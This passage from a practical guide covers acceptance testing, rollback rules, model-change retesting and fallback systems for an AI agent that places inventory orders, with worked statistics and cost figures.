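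The test also rejects many good agents. One that makes a serious error in 1 of 2,000 decisions meets the standard with room to spare but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without any. A company can allow for some errors by extending the test:

| Serious errors seen | Decisions needed for the same confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

Staff have to choose the length of the test beforehand. If they restart the count after every error, almost any agent will pass eventually. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 19,000 decisions on average to make 3,000 in a row without an error, which takes 19 days at 1,000 decisions a day. A restart is justified if staff have found and fixed the cause of the error, but they should still limit the number of attempts.

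The rule for stepping back needs the same care. Suppose a company returns an agent to advising after two serious errors in a block of 3,000 decisions. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 1 in 1,000 would trigger this in 80% of blocks, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 in about 4%. At 1,000 orders a day, the company would still send the better agent back without good reason four or five times a year, so stepping back should be routine and take only hours. If it is slow or embarrassing, managers will look for reasons not to do it. After a single serious error, the company can pause that kind of order until someone has found the cause.

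#### When conditions change

The calculation assumes that every decision carries the same risk, independently of the others. Suppose an agent makes no serious errors on normal days but gets 1 order in 10 wrong when a port is closed, which happens on 1 day in 100. Its overall error rate is 1 in 1,000. At 1,000 orders a day the test takes three days, and there is a 97% chance that no port closes in that time and the agent passes. An agent with that error rate is supposed to pass only 5% of the time.

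The company would have to run the test for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one closure. The requirement should therefore set a minimum period as well as a number of decisions, and staff should test rare events separately in simulations. Combining sites does not help if the same closed port affects all of them.

The count also has to start again when the supplier changes the model, because the old model made the clean decisions and the new one may fail where it succeeded. In fiscal 2025, for example, testers of the F-35's flight software wrote 17 reports of faults in one version, many of them in functions that had worked before, and DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate testing after changes. Replaying old orders will catch some faults of this kind in an agent within hours. A new run of 3,000 live proposals takes three days at the large depot but 150 days at one that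 places 20 orders a day. Some model providers have promised 60 days' notice, which is too short for such a run, so a small site needs to share tests with similar sites or rely more on simulation.

### What going back requires

A company can go back to the old method only if it is still running, with current data and people who know how to use it. Companies most easily neglect the data. Suppose the agent has ordered 40 filters and the old software has no record of the order. When staff switch back, the software's stock count is 45, below its reorder point of 50, so it orders 40 more. Both systems therefore have to record every order, delivery and change to a reorder point while they run side by side.

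In August 2023 an F-35 unit maintained four jets for six flying days with its squadron server offline, using only the mechanics' laptops. It then needed three flying days to update the server's records. The unit had time to prepare, and found the contractor's instructions useful but incomplete. If catching up always took half as long as the time away, a company returning to its old system after 90 days would need 45 days to update its records. Copying each transaction there as it happens avoids most of that delay.

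Before the agent places its first real order, the team should choose a quiet time to rehearse going back to the old method. Someone switches the agent off, the old method takes over, and staff compare the open orders in both systems. At the filter depot, the switch back has to take less than two and a half days, because that is how long the safety stock lasts. The rehearsal also shows whether the old software still has a valid licence and whether anyone remembers how to adjust it.

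#### What it costs, and when to stop paying

| Cost of keeping the old ordering software | Basis | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and security updates | Supplier's fee | $90,000 |
| Copying transactions | Maintaining the link | $15,000 |
| Comparing the two systems | 1 hour on 250 working days at $45 | $11,250 |
| Total | | $116,250 |

If having to abandon the agent without the old software to return to would cost $1.5 million in lost sales and emergency work, keeping that software is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is above about 8% a year. The chance is probably higher than that in the first year. It falls as the agent gets through busy seasons and disruptions, and rises again when the company changes the model or adds a new kind of order.

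The company can retire the old software once the agent has worked within the standard for a full year, including the busiest season, at least one model change and one successful return to the old software. Before then, the company also needs a cheaper fallback, such as the simple formula running inside the purchasing system, with planners who practise ordering by hand. The formula costs almost nothing to keep, so it can stay permanently.

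Managers should set a date for this decision when the agent starts, because an old system without one tends to survive. Every year it needs more security updates, fewer people understand it, and the two sets of records may drift apart. When the date comes, staff can first make the old software read-only, so that people can look up past orders but not place new ones. They can switch it off once the last order placed through it has arrived and they have copied its history to a format the company controls.
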